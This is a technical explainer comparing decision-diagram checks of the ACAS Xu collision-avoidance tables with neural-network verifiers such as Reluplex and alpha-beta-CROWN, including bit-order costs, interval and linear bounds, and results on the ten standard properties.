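A relational property compares variables with each other, as in "the intruder is no faster than the ownship". Boniol and colleagues present the ability to check such properties as an advantage over neural-network verifiers, which typically take a separate range for each input. Encoding the condition requires a diagram for x ≤ y, whose size depends heavily on the bit order.

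Suppose that a diagram checks whether x ≤ y, where x and y are n-bit numbers in ordinary binary, and that it alternates between their bits, starting with the highest. At each position, one node tests the bit of x, and each of its two branches leads to a separate node that tests the bit of y. If the bits are equal, the comparison continues at the next position. If they differ, the answer is true when the bit of x is 0 and false when it is 1. Each position takes three nodes except the last, where x ≤ y is certain if the bit of x is 0, so only the other branch needs to test y. The total is 3(n − 1) + 2 = 3n − 1 nodes.

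Now suppose all the bits of x come first. Bryant suggests thinking of a diagram as a machine that reads the bits in order and stores enough information to work out the answer. After reading x, the machine must have stored the exact value of x, because each of the 2ⁿ values allows a different set of values for y. The tests on x must therefore lead to 2ⁿ different places. A single node leads to two places, and each further node adds at most one, so the diagram needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 nodes before it reaches y.

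Gray code, which Boniol and colleagues use for their indices, complicates the comparison slightly. A 1 in the next position means a larger number if the bits so far contain an even number of 1s, and a smaller number if they contain an odd number. For example, 4 is 110 and 7 is 100, so after the shared first 1, the larger number has a 0. Until the comparison is decided, the bits of x and y are identical, so both contain the same number of 1s. The diagram therefore only needs separate nodes for odd and even counts, which at most doubles the number of nodes at each position. Working through the cases gives 6n − 5 nodes for n ≥ 2 bits, so the size still grows linearly.

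| Bits per number | Alternating, ordinary binary | Alternating, Gray code | All of x first (minimum for the tests on x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 11 | 19 | 15 |
| 6 | 17 | 31 | 63 |
| 16 | 47 | 91 | 65,535 |
| 32 | 95 | 187 | 4,294,967,295 |

For ACAS Xu, the bit order hardly matters because each speed has only four bits. The original order puts all the bits of the ownship's speed before those of the intruder's. With that order, the complete diagram for x ≤ y would have 41 nodes in ordinary binary. After CUDD's reordering, the bits of the two speeds are mostly close together.

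The bits store each speed's position in a list of grid values, so comparing the bits is the same as comparing the speeds only if both speeds use the same list. If the lists differ, a program can check all 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of speeds and build the diagram from those that satisfy the condition.

More general comparisons are possible too. Bartzis and Bultan (2003), in *Construction of Efficient BDDs for Bounded Arithmetic Constraints*, show how to build diagrams for linear constraints such as 2x − 3y < 1. Their diagrams test the lowest bits of all the variables first, then the next lowest, and so on. This works like addition by hand, where only the carry has to be remembered from one column to the next. The carry stays small if the coefficients are small. For v variables with b bits each and coefficients aᵢ, the number of nodes is at most proportional to

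v · b · Σ|aᵢ|.

Combining several constraints multiplies the sums of their coefficients, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of constraints, but still only linearly with the number of variables and bits. Multiplying two variables is much harder, because Bryant proved that the diagrams for the product of two n-bit numbers grow exponentially with n, whatever the order of the bits. Bartzis and Bultan also found that the size can grow exponentially with the number of variables if their upper limits differ and are not powers of two. This applies to the ACAS Xu variables, but the effect is limited because there are only six.

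The method of Bartzis and Bultan also assumes that the bits represent the number itself, not its position in a list. If the grid values are unevenly spaced, a constraint that is linear in speeds or distances isn't linear in their list positions. For two variables, a program can again go through all pairs of values, but each additional variable multiplies the number of combinations.

### A slower intruder behind the ownship

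Boniol and colleagues demonstrate a relational property with one of their own, Property 11. It requires clear of conflict when all of the following are true:

- The intruder's speed is at most the ownship's speed.
- The distance is between 8,500 and 62,000 feet.
- The intruder is directly behind the ownship (θ between −3.1416 and −3.1316 radians).
- The two aircraft have almost the same heading (ψ between −0.06 and 0.06 radians).

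They build a diagram for each range and one for the speed comparison, join them with "and", and intersect the result with the controller and "not clear of conflict". The intersection is empty for all five tables, so they report that the property holds for every previous advisory.

The property shows that the method can handle a comparison between variables, but it isn't a demanding test of the controller. An aircraft that follows another on the same heading at a lower speed falls further behind, although Boniol and colleagues describe such an intruder as approaching. The property also covers few states. If the 39 values of each angle are evenly spaced around the circle, they are about 0.165 radians apart, so each angle range contains at most one of them. If both speeds use the same 12 values, 78 of the 144 pairs satisfy the comparison. With at most 41 distances and 10 values of τ, the property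 covers at most 31,980 states per table, or less than 0.04 percent of the table's states.

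## How do neural-network verifiers use intervals, and what do they lose?

A decision diagram represents a finite table exactly, so a program can check a property on it without estimating. A neural-network verifier usually starts with an estimate of the network's possible outputs and spends most of its time improving that estimate.

### Intervals in a small network

Consider a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output:

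y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

At least one of the units always outputs 0, and the sum is the absolute value of x. If x lies between −1 and 1, then y lies between 0 and 1.

Interval propagation estimates this range by calculating a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The upper limit does the reverse. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the input's limits gives the output's limits.

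| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| −x | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(−x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| y | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

Only the last row is wrong. For y to reach 2, both units would have to output 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. The intervals give each unit's range but don't record that both units depend on the same x.

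The range 0 to 2 is an over-approximation, which means it contains every output the network can produce and some that it can't. It is enough to prove that y ≤ 3, but not that y ≤ 1.5, although that is also true. Nor is it enough to disprove the false property y ≤ 0.9, because it doesn't show that any output above 0.9 actually occurs. Disproving that property requires a concrete input that violates it, such as x = 1. Many verifiers search for such an input before they calculate any bounds, often by following the slope of the network's output towards a violation.

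### Branch and bound

The bounds improve if the program splits the input range at 0. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same bounds. Since y ≤ 1.5 holds in both halves, it holds over the whole range.

This is the simplest case of branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure as a queue of subproblems. Each has a safety margin, the smallest amount by which the estimated outputs satisfy the property. If the property is y ≤ 1.5, the margin is 1.5 minus the upper bound on y.

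1. The program takes a subproblem from the queue, starting with the whole problem, and calculates its margin. Here the margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.
2. If the margin is positive, this subproblem is finished.
3. If it is negative, the program chooses a ReLU unit and adds two subproblems to the queue, one where the unit's input is at least 0 and one where it is negative. Here both have a margin of 0.5.
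4. When the queue is empty, the property is proved.

In this network, fixing the sign of a unit's input is the same as splitting x at 0. In larger networks the two differ, and a verifier can do either. Splitting the input ranges gives narrower bounds throughout the network. Once the sign of a unit's input is fixed, the verifier no longer needs an estimate for that unit, because the unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs 0.

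A split can occasionally make the margin worse, because some verifiers choose new bounds for each subproblem and these don't always lie inside the old ones. Ren and colleagues measured how often the margin worsens in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions. On five image-classification networks, the margin fell in at most 3.4 percent of the steps from a problem to a subproblem.

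### Reluplex

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, instead searches directly for an input that violates the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities.

Apart from its ReLUs, a network is such a system. Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) explains that these choices quickly overwhelm a general SMT solver. A network with 300 ReLUs, like those for ACAS Xu, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

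Reluplex delays these choices as long as possible. It stores each unit's input and output as two variables and temporarily lets them violate the ReLU function.

1. All variables start at 0, even if this violates some of their limits.
2. If a variable is outside its limits, the program moves it back inside and adjusts other variables that have room to move, so that the linear equations still hold. This is the ordinary simplex method.
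3. If a pair violates the ReLU function, the program changes one of the two variables to repair it. This can push another variable outside its limits, which sends the program back to step 2.
4. If the same pair keeps needing repairs, the program splits on it and treats the two signs as separate cases. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five repairs.
5. The search ends when all the limits and pairs are satisfied, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has led to a contradiction, which proves the property.

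Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has the same equations as the small one above. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. In the table, unit p receives x and unit q receives −x.

| Change | x | p in | p out | q in | q out | y | Remaining problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
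| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not the sum of the two outputs |
| Raise p's output | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p violates the ReLU function |
| Raise p's input | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p's input is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q's input is not −x |
| Lower q's input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The answer is x = 0.5, and the program found it without splitting. (The table simplifies the bookkeeping. Simplex gives each equation an extra variable that must equal 0, and an equation that fails appears as an extra variable outside its limits.)

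To prove that no counterexample exists, Reluplex also uses intervals, whose limits it tightens as it goes. Suppose x is between −1 and 1 and it is looking for a violation of y ≤ 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, so both must output more than 0.5 for y to exceed 1.5. If p outputs more than 0.5, then x is greater than 0.5. The input of q is then below −0.5, so q outputs 0, which is a contradiction. Reasoning backwards from the output proves the property without a split, whereas a single forward pass of intervals left it undecided.

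Tightening was also very useful on the ACAS Xu networks, where Katz and colleagues often found that after the program had split on about 10 percent of the units, the tighter limits determined the signs of all the others. The program can also trace a contradiction back to the split that caused it. If it is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once.

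Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound and complete, although the proof assumes exact arithmetic and their program used rounded numbers for speed.

### Bounds that keep track of the input

Intervals lose precision because they don't record how each value depends on the inputs. α,β-CROWN keeps some of this information by using linear functions as bounds instead of constants.

Suppose the input s of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph of ReLU(s) has a corner at 0. A straight line between its two ends lies above it, and any line through the corner with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below it:

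αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l) / (u − l)

In the small network, the upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). When the program adds them, x cancels out, which gives y ≤ 1. This is the true maximum, so the linear bounds prove y ≤ 1.5 without a split.

The lower bound depends on the choice of slopes. A slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives y ≥ x, which only guarantees that y is at least −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0. The α in the verifier's name refers to a step that searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and the β refers to a method for including the results of earlier splits in the bounds.

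Linear bounds can also lose precision. Consider a second network,

z = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x),

whose output is always 0, because the two terms are equal. Again, x lies between −1 and 1.

| Method | Bounds on y | Bounds on z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True range | 0 to 1 | exactly 0 |
| Intervals | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Intervals, after splitting at 0 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
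| Linear bounds, after splitting at 0 | 0 to 1 | exactly 0 |

Before the split, the linear bounds on z combine an upper line for one term with a lower line for the other, and the gap between the lines remains. After the split, both terms are linear and they cancel. Intervals can't prove z ≤ 0 however often the program splits the input, because for x between two positive numbers l and u they give a range of −2(u − l) to 2(u − l), and the upper end shrinks but stays above 0. Whether a search is certain to finish therefore depends on the kind of bounds as well as on the splitting.

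α,β-CROWN has other ways to tighten its bounds. It can add linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations of units, and for small networks it can pass the problem to an integer-programming solver. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a newer step that removes the parts of a subproblem that can't contain a violation. The verifier's developers say that it cuts problem size and running time by more than half when they verify one type of stability proof for controllers.

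### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers pass a geometric shape, often a zonotope, through the network. A zonotope represents each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of terms that each vary between −1 and 1. Values can share terms, which records how they are related.

In the first example, x is a single term, e₁. The zonotope for each ReLU adds a new term to cover its approximation error:

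ReLU(x): 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4

ReLU(−x): 1/4 − e₁/2 + e₃/4

In the sum, e₁ cancels and leaves 1/2 + e₂/4 + e₃/4, which lies between 0 and 1. For z, the same method gives −1 to 1, like the linear bounds. The verifiers CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, use zonotopes.

A star set also allows linear constraints on the terms. When the program splits a zonotope on a ReLU, the pieces are usually not zonotopes, so it has to approximate them. With a star set, it can describe each piece exactly by adding a constraint such as "this unit's input is at least 0". Following both pieces at every split gives the exact set of possible outputs.

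NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can use star sets in this way. If a property is false, NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples, much as a decision diagram represents all of them. The exact analysis takes a lot of computation, so in the competitions NNV first tries random simulations, then two coarser approximations, and finally the exact method.

### What the search recovers

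Many neural-network verifiers can give an exact answer about the network even though their bounds are approximate, because they use the bounds to discard cases and then search the rest. The networks themselves only approximate the tables, and Boniol and colleagues write that approaches based on neural networks "introduce approximation artifacts".

The search can be complete because a ReLU network has a finite number of sign combinations. Once every sign is fixed, the network is a linear function on a region with flat sides, and linear programming can determine whether that region contains a violation. PyRAT's developers, in a statement included by Kaulen and colleagues, say that the tool always reaches a true-or-false answer on ReLU networks, given enough time. The developers of nnenum, which uses star sets, also describe it as complete. The argument doesn't apply to smooth functions such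 as the sigmoid, because no finite number of splits divides a curve into straight pieces.

The 2026 competition shows how much the search contributes on ACAS Xu. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, looks for a counterexample and then calculates good linear bounds without splitting. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties and left the other 61 percent undecided, while five verifiers with a full search proved all 139 in the time allowed.

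### Must the inputs form a box?

Boniol and colleagues count relational properties as an advantage of decision diagrams because neural-network verifiers "typically" rely on intervals and "simple box-shaped input domains". A box gives each input its own fixed range, so it can't express a comparison between two inputs.

This is a fair description of common practice. The input region for the head-on encounter that Katz and colleagues tested is a box, as are the input regions for most robustness tests in the competitions. Boxes are popular partly because they reduce the computation needed. At the end of linear bound propagation, the program has to minimise a linear function of the inputs, such as 3x₁ − 2x₂. On a box, it can use the lowest x₁ and the highest x₂. If a constraint links x₁ and x₂, it has to solve a small optimisation problem instead.

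But verifiers are not limited to boxes. Reluplex already accepted any linear constraint of the form

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … ≤ d,

and the speed comparison in Property 11, the relational property that Boniol and colleagues checked, is v_int − v_own ≤ 0. All the other conditions in Property 11 are ranges, so Reluplex could have represented the entire property in 2017. Boniol and colleagues do not try it on the networks.

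A verifier that accepts only boxes can still handle Property 11 if it accepts several of them, as the competition format allows. The table has twelve ownship speeds. For each one, a box can fix the ownship's speed and let the intruder's speed range from its minimum up to the same value. These twelve boxes cover every grid state in which the intruder is no faster than the ownship. To cover the speeds in between, each box has to span a small range of ownship speeds. These wider boxes also include some states where the intruder is slightly faster. If the property holds in those states too, the proof is valid. Otherwise, narrower boxes may be necessary.

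Another method is to move the comparison to the network's output. The developers of LinearizeNN, a competition benchmark based on a controller for taxiing aircraft, needed to check that the network's output y stays close to a linear function of its input x:

Ax + b + lower margin ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + upper margin

The competition's format didn't let them compare outputs with inputs, so they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output and a linear layer that calculates the necessary combinations. The verifier then only has to compare outputs with constants.

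The same trick works for Property 11. An engineer can add an output d = v_own − v_int and search an ordinary box for a state where d is at least 0 and another advisory scores better than clear of conflict. The disadvantage is that the verifier checks a modified network instead of the one used in flight.

### A common language for properties

The competition's format for properties is called VNN-LIB. A file in this format lists the conditions that an input and its output must meet to violate the property. If the verifier shows that no input meets them all, the property holds. This is the same idea as intersecting decision diagrams and checking whether the result is empty.

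The first version of the VNN-LIB format was limited to one network with one set of inputs and one set of outputs, and it had no precise grammar. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), developers therefore built incompatible variants.

This may explain why accounts of the first version differ. Ladner and colleagues say it couldn't express linear constraints, while Roy and colleagues say its arithmetic operations were the same as those in version 2.0. In practice, verifiers probably differed in whether they accepted a comparison between two inputs.

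Version 2.0, released in 2026, settles the question with a formal grammar in which both sides of a comparison can be arithmetic expressions. If X is the list of a network's five inputs, in the order used for ACAS Xu, the speed condition of Property 11 takes one line:

`(assert (<= X[4] X[3]))`

If the network uses rescaled speeds, the comparison also needs suitable coefficients, but it remains linear. The grammar also allows variables to be multiplied together. It has no sine or cosine, so a benchmark on electrical power flow that builds these functions into the network itself would still need to do so.

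A verifier may be unable to decide a property even if the format can express it. Support for version 2.0 is already fairly broad, though. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 file, and that the tools could handle most of them. Tools fell back on the older format when they couldn't parse something in the new one.

### Two copies of one network

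Some properties compare the network's outputs for two different inputs. Monotonicity, for example, requires an output to move in only one direction as an input increases. For ACAS Xu, an engineer might require that the score for "clear of conflict" never get worse when the intruder is farther away and nothing else changes. A counterexample is a pair of states, so no condition on a single state can express this requirement.

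The solution is to give the verifier two copies of the network, one with input x and output f(x), the other with input x′ and output f(x′). If lower scores are better, the verifier searches for two states where:

- the distance in x′ is at least the distance in x
- all the other inputs are equal
- the score for clear of conflict is higher in f(x′) than in f(x).

Global robustness works similarly. Local robustness requires that small changes to one particular input, such as a given image, leave the network's decision unchanged. Since that input is fixed, the allowed changes can form a box. Global robustness covers every pair of nearby inputs x and x′. For example, it may require that if no component of the input changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than δ. Both x and x′ can vary, so the condition |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ ε connects two variables. It is still linear because it is equivalent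 to the two inequalities xᵢ − xᵢ′ ≤ ε and xᵢ′ − xᵢ ≤ ε.

Before version 2.0, engineers had to merge the copies into one large network. Roy and colleagues point out that this kept verifiers from using information about one copy to narrow the bounds on the other. In version 2.0, a file can declare that two networks are equal. It can also declare that they have the same structure but different weights, which is useful for comparing a network with a retrained or compressed version.

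Simple intervals handle comparisons like these especially poorly. If x and x′ are equal, f(x) − f(x′) is always 0, but intervals treat the two copies as unrelated and give a wide range, as they did for z. Shared terms help, and PyRAT's developers credit their zonotopes with making it possible to check the new kinds of properties. Using two copies of an ACAS Xu network also doubles the ReLU units to 600, which squares the worst-case number of sign combinations.

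The 2026 competition included 50 queries labelled as monotonicity tests for ACAS Xu, and another 50 on ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. Both sets were available only in version 2.0. α,β-CROWN scored highest on both, so it must have solved at least some queries in each.

A decision diagram could also check pairs of states by using another thirty bits for the second state. But the diagrams that Boniol and colleagues built don't contain scores, so they could compare the two states' advisories but not check the monotonicity property above.

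## What did each method find on ACAS Xu?

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to test Reluplex, and researchers have since used them to test both methods. Each property consists of ranges for the inputs, a requirement on the output and a list of the networks it applies to. A list is needed because each of the 45 networks covers only one previous advisory and one value of τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

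### The ten properties

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the ownship | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | All 45 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the worst score | The 36 whose previous advisory was a turn |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship | Not clear of conflict | All except previous advisory clear of conflict with τ = 60, 80 or 100 |
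| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead and flying the same way, but slower | Not clear of conflict | Same 42 as property 3 |
| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 feet away, approaching from the left | Strong right | Clear of conflict, τ = 0 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead | Clear of conflict | Clear of conflict, τ = 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation, intruder anywhere | No strong turn | Clear of conflict, τ = 100 |
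| 8 | Large vertical separation, intruder behind on a similar heading | Clear of conflict or weak left | Weak left, τ = 100 |
| 9 | Slow intruder nearby, ahead and slightly to the right | Strong left | Weak right, τ = 5 |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away and not ahead | Clear of conflict | Strong left, τ = 20 |

Properties 1 and 2 concern the scores, of which the lowest is best. The other eight concern only the winning advisory.

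Katz and colleagues wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turning advisories, that regions with one advisory contain no isolated exceptions, and that the networks don't advise strong turns when τ is high. None of these properties covers collision avoidance, which depends on a sequence of decisions.

### Results on the networks

Reluplex settled 166 of its 171 queries. Later verifiers answered the other five and corrected one of its answers.

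| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Current answer for the same networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 45 proved |
| 2 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 2 proved, 34 violated |
| 3 | 42 proved | 42 proved |
| 4 | 42 proved | 42 proved |
| 5 | proved | proved |
| 6 | proved | proved |
| 7 | timeout | violated |
| 8 | violated | violated |
| 9 | proved | proved |
| 10 | proved | proved |

Reluplex took more than four and a half days to complete its 41 proofs of property 1. A year later, ReluVal, an interval-based verifier described in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), finished checking the property on all 45 networks in about four hours. In the 2026 competition, the verifier PyRAT took less than three seconds for each network. ReluVal also finished checking property 7 in about two and a half hours, which Reluplex had failed to do in a day.

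The competition results imply, by elimination, that property 7 is violated. Ladner and colleagues report 186 queries, of which 47 have a counterexample. If the queries are numbered by property and then by network, 39 of these violations belong to property 2, three to property 3 and three to property 4. That leaves two for properties 5 to 10. Reluplex had already proved properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 and found a counterexample to property 8, so the other violation must belong to property 7.

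The correction concerns property 2 on the network for strong left and τ = 1. Reluplex reported a counterexample there, but *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* attributes it to a rounding error, and the competition's verifiers proved the property. (It also says that the network for strong right and τ = 5 has no violation, but several verifiers in the competition found one.)

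### Is a violation dangerous?

A network that violates property 2 gives the "clear of conflict" advisory the worst score, so it advises a turn even though the intruder is more than ten miles away. Katz and colleagues decided this was acceptable. They explain that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network may continue a turn that is no longer necessary.

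A bias towards repeating the previous advisory can't be the whole explanation. The competition also tested property 2 on the nine networks whose previous advisory was clear of conflict, which Katz and colleagues had left out. The five of these with τ between 1 and 40 seconds violate the property, even though such a bias should improve the score for clear of conflict rather than make it the worst.

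But a turn isn't necessarily wrong in these situations. Property 2 doesn't limit either angle, so it includes encounters in which the ownship flies straight at the intruder. At 1,145 feet per second, its lowest speed under the property, the ownship would cover 55,948 feet in 49 seconds. An early turn could be sensible if the aircraft are also about to lose their vertical separation.

The competition also tested properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks, and both fail on the three that Katz and colleagues had excluded. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020), which presents another verification algorithm, labels two of these networks "unsafe" for property 3. But in that property the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass in less than a second, while the vertical separation lasts at least another minute. In property 4 they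 pass within nine seconds. "Clear of conflict" looks like the right advisory in both cases, so the exclusions make sense.

Eleven of the competition's 47 violations are therefore on networks outside the original scope: five for property 2 and three each for properties 3 and 4.

A yes-or-no result also doesn't show how common violations are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) estimates their number for property 2 on the network for weak left and τ = 60. With inputs restricted to three decimal places, it reports at least 23,547 violating points, whereas an ordinary verifier would return one.

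### Results on the tables

Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten properties on their decision diagrams, each of which covers one previous advisory. They applied property 8 only to the diagram for weak left, because the property's description mentions that advisory.

| Property | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails |
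| 2 | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| 3 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 4 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 5 | holds | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| 6 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 7 | holds | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| 8 | – | holds | – | – | – |
| 9 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 10 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |

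Ten of the 46 results are failures. Six concern properties 1 and 2, which the diagrams cannot express as written, and the other four are for previous advisories that the original properties didn't cover. The failures therefore don't establish Boniol and colleagues' conclusion that several properties that Reluplex proved on a few networks do not hold on the tables, which are the reference for the whole system.

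### Properties 1 and 2 without scores

Because the diagrams hold no scores, Boniol and colleagues must have replaced both requirements with something else, but they don't explain what.

The obvious replacement is "the advisory is clear of conflict". The results are consistent with this guess, because Properties 1 and 2 have the same input ranges, so this replacement would make them the same property, and their rows in the table are identical.

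If the guess is right, the diagrams tested a different property from the one Reluplex proved, so a failure on the diagram doesn't contradict Reluplex's proofs. For example, if clear of conflict scores 1,200 and weak left scores 1,100, Property 1 holds because 1,200 is below 1,500. But the controller fails the replacement property because it advises the left turn, which has the lower score.

The replacement is also stricter than property 2, which holds even if clear of conflict ranks second, third or fourth. The replacement holds after weak left and weak right, so property 2 also holds in those cases unless all five scores are equal. Property 2 may still hold where the replacement fails.

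The networks also violate the replacement property, because any network that violates property 2 advises a turn. This happens in all nine networks for which the previous advisory is weak left, and in eight of the nine for weak right. The tables for those two previous advisories have no violations of the replacement property.

The original tables contain the scores, so a simple loop through their rows could check property 2 exactly as Katz and colleagues wrote it. It could also check property 1, though the limit of 1,500 is only meaningful if the tables' scores are on the same scale as the networks'. Boniol and colleagues looked up their counterexamples in the tables but don't report the scores they found.

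### Properties 5 to 10 on matching cases

For each of the last six properties, the network that Katz and colleagues chose determines which table to compare it with.

| Property | Previous advisory | τ of the network | Network | Table for that previous advisory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Clear of conflict | 0 | holds | holds |
| 6 | Clear of conflict | 0 | holds | holds |
| 7 | Clear of conflict | 100 | fails | holds |
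| 8 | Weak left | 100 | fails | holds |
| 9 | Weak right | 5 | holds | holds |
| 10 | Strong left | 20 | holds | holds |

The tables satisfy all six. Property 5 fails only after weak right and strong right, and property 7 only after weak left and weak right, all of which are outside the original scope. Except for property 1, which can't be compared without the scores, no table violates a property that Reluplex proved on the matching network.

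The results for the network and the table differ only on properties 7 and 8, which fail on the network and hold on the table. For property 8, this matches what Katz and colleagues reported in 2017. Their counterexample was an input on which the network's output differed from that of the lookup table used at the time. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected to correct it by retraining the network.

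Boniol and colleagues object that the original paper tested only some of the networks "without a clear explanation". This is partly fair. The choice of networks is clear for properties 7, 8 and 9, because the descriptions of 7 and 8 mention a large vertical separation and those of 8 and 9 include a previous advisory. But property 10 is described only as the network advising clear of conflict for a distant intruder, which doesn't explain why it should apply only after strong left and at τ = 20. Extending such a property to the whole system is a reasonable experiment.

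However, a failure in the extended version is not necessarily a fault. The previous advisory is an input because the best advisory can depend on it. For example, an aircraft already turning right may not need the strong right turn that property 5 requires of one flying straight.

The failures of property 7 are harder to understand. When vertical separation is large, the tables can advise a strong turn after a weak turn, but never after a strong one. A controller that tends to repeat its previous advice should do the opposite. The counterexamples might explain this, but Boniol and colleagues don't print them. They don't count them either, although a decision diagram makes counting easy, so a failure could involve a single state or a large region.

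### Which states did the diagrams check?

The networks for properties 5 to 10 each have a fixed τ, while each table contains ten values of τ. Boniol and colleagues don't say which values they included, but their results show that they can't have used all ten for every property.

Properties 5 and 7 both hold on the table for clear of conflict. Property 5 requires a strong right turn in its states, and property 7 forbids strong turns in all of its states, so the two can't have any states in common. But the ranges of property 5 lie entirely inside those of property 7, and property 5 does cover some states, because it fails on two of the other tables, which appear to use the same grid. The two checks must therefore have used different values of τ. Perhaps Boniol and colleagues took τ from the original networks, using low values for property 5 and high ones for property 7.

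The choice of τ values also matters for property 3, which holds on the table for clear of conflict but fails on the corresponding networks at τ = 60, 80 and 100. If Boniol and colleagues left out high values of τ, as Katz and colleagues did, the results agree. If they included them, the table gives a turn advisory in encounters where the networks give none.

Rounding creates another difference. Property 5 covers distances from 250 to 400 feet. Suppose a hypothetical grid has values at 300 and 450 feet. The controller would round a measured distance of 390 feet, which is inside the range, to 450 and use the advisory stored there. A check limited to grid values between 250 and 400 would miss that advisory. To cover the same encounters as the network property, the diagram's condition must include every grid state that a measurement in the range could round to. Boniol and colleagues don't say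 whether they widened their ranges to do this.

### How often do the networks match the tables?

Boniol and colleagues compared five networks with their tables, dividing the states by whether the table advises a turn. They used the first network for each previous advisory, which is the one for τ = 0 in the numbering of Katz and colleagues.

| Previous advisory | Agreement where the table says clear of conflict | Agreement where the table advises a turn |
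| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear of conflict | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| Weak left | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| Weak right | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| Strong left | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| Strong right | 98.22% | 59.87% |

(The paper numbers the networks from 1 to 5. The previous advisories in this table assume that it follows the usual order.)

Separate figures are useful because the clear-of-conflict advisory covers much of the state space, so a single average would hide the poor agreement on turns. Boniol and colleagues see the low figures as a systematic weakness of neural networks in the regions that matter most for safety. These regions are narrow and have complicated boundaries that a network must reproduce, and a small shift in a boundary changes the advisory.

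But the figures don't show how serious the disagreements are. A network that advises weak left where the table advises strong left counts as wrong, just like one that advises no turn or a turn in the opposite direction. Separating these cases would show how often the networks miss a necessary turn.

It is also unclear whether the comparison was limited to states with τ = 0. Boniol and colleagues say they used all states in each set. If that includes all ten values of τ, they tested each network mostly on states that the complete system would send to one of the eight other networks for the same previous advisory. The complete system's agreement could then be quite different.

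### Did the networks learn from these tables?

The networks cover nine values of τ and the newer tables cover ten, so the two probably come from different versions of ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues describe their networks as an early prototype. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used appear to follow ED-275, an ACAS Xu standard that the European aviation standards body EUROCAE published in December 2020, more than three years after the Reluplex paper.

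If so, the low agreement on turns reflects both compression losses and changes to the table itself, so it is a poor measure of how well neural networks can compress ACAS Xu.

The same problem affects the comparison of properties. Property 7 fails on the 2017 network and holds on the newer table, but this could reflect a training error or a design change. The evidence for a training error is better for property 8, because Katz and colleagues found that the network disagreed with the table from the same period.

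Researchers could separate the effects either by training new networks on the newer tables and repeating the comparison, or by building decision diagrams from the older table and checking the ten properties on them.

### Is the table or the property right?

When a table violates a property, either the table or the property must be wrong, or the property must apply to fewer situations than its wording suggests. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the system's "ground truth" should be the exact decision logic of the tables or written requirements that describe how an aircraft should behave.

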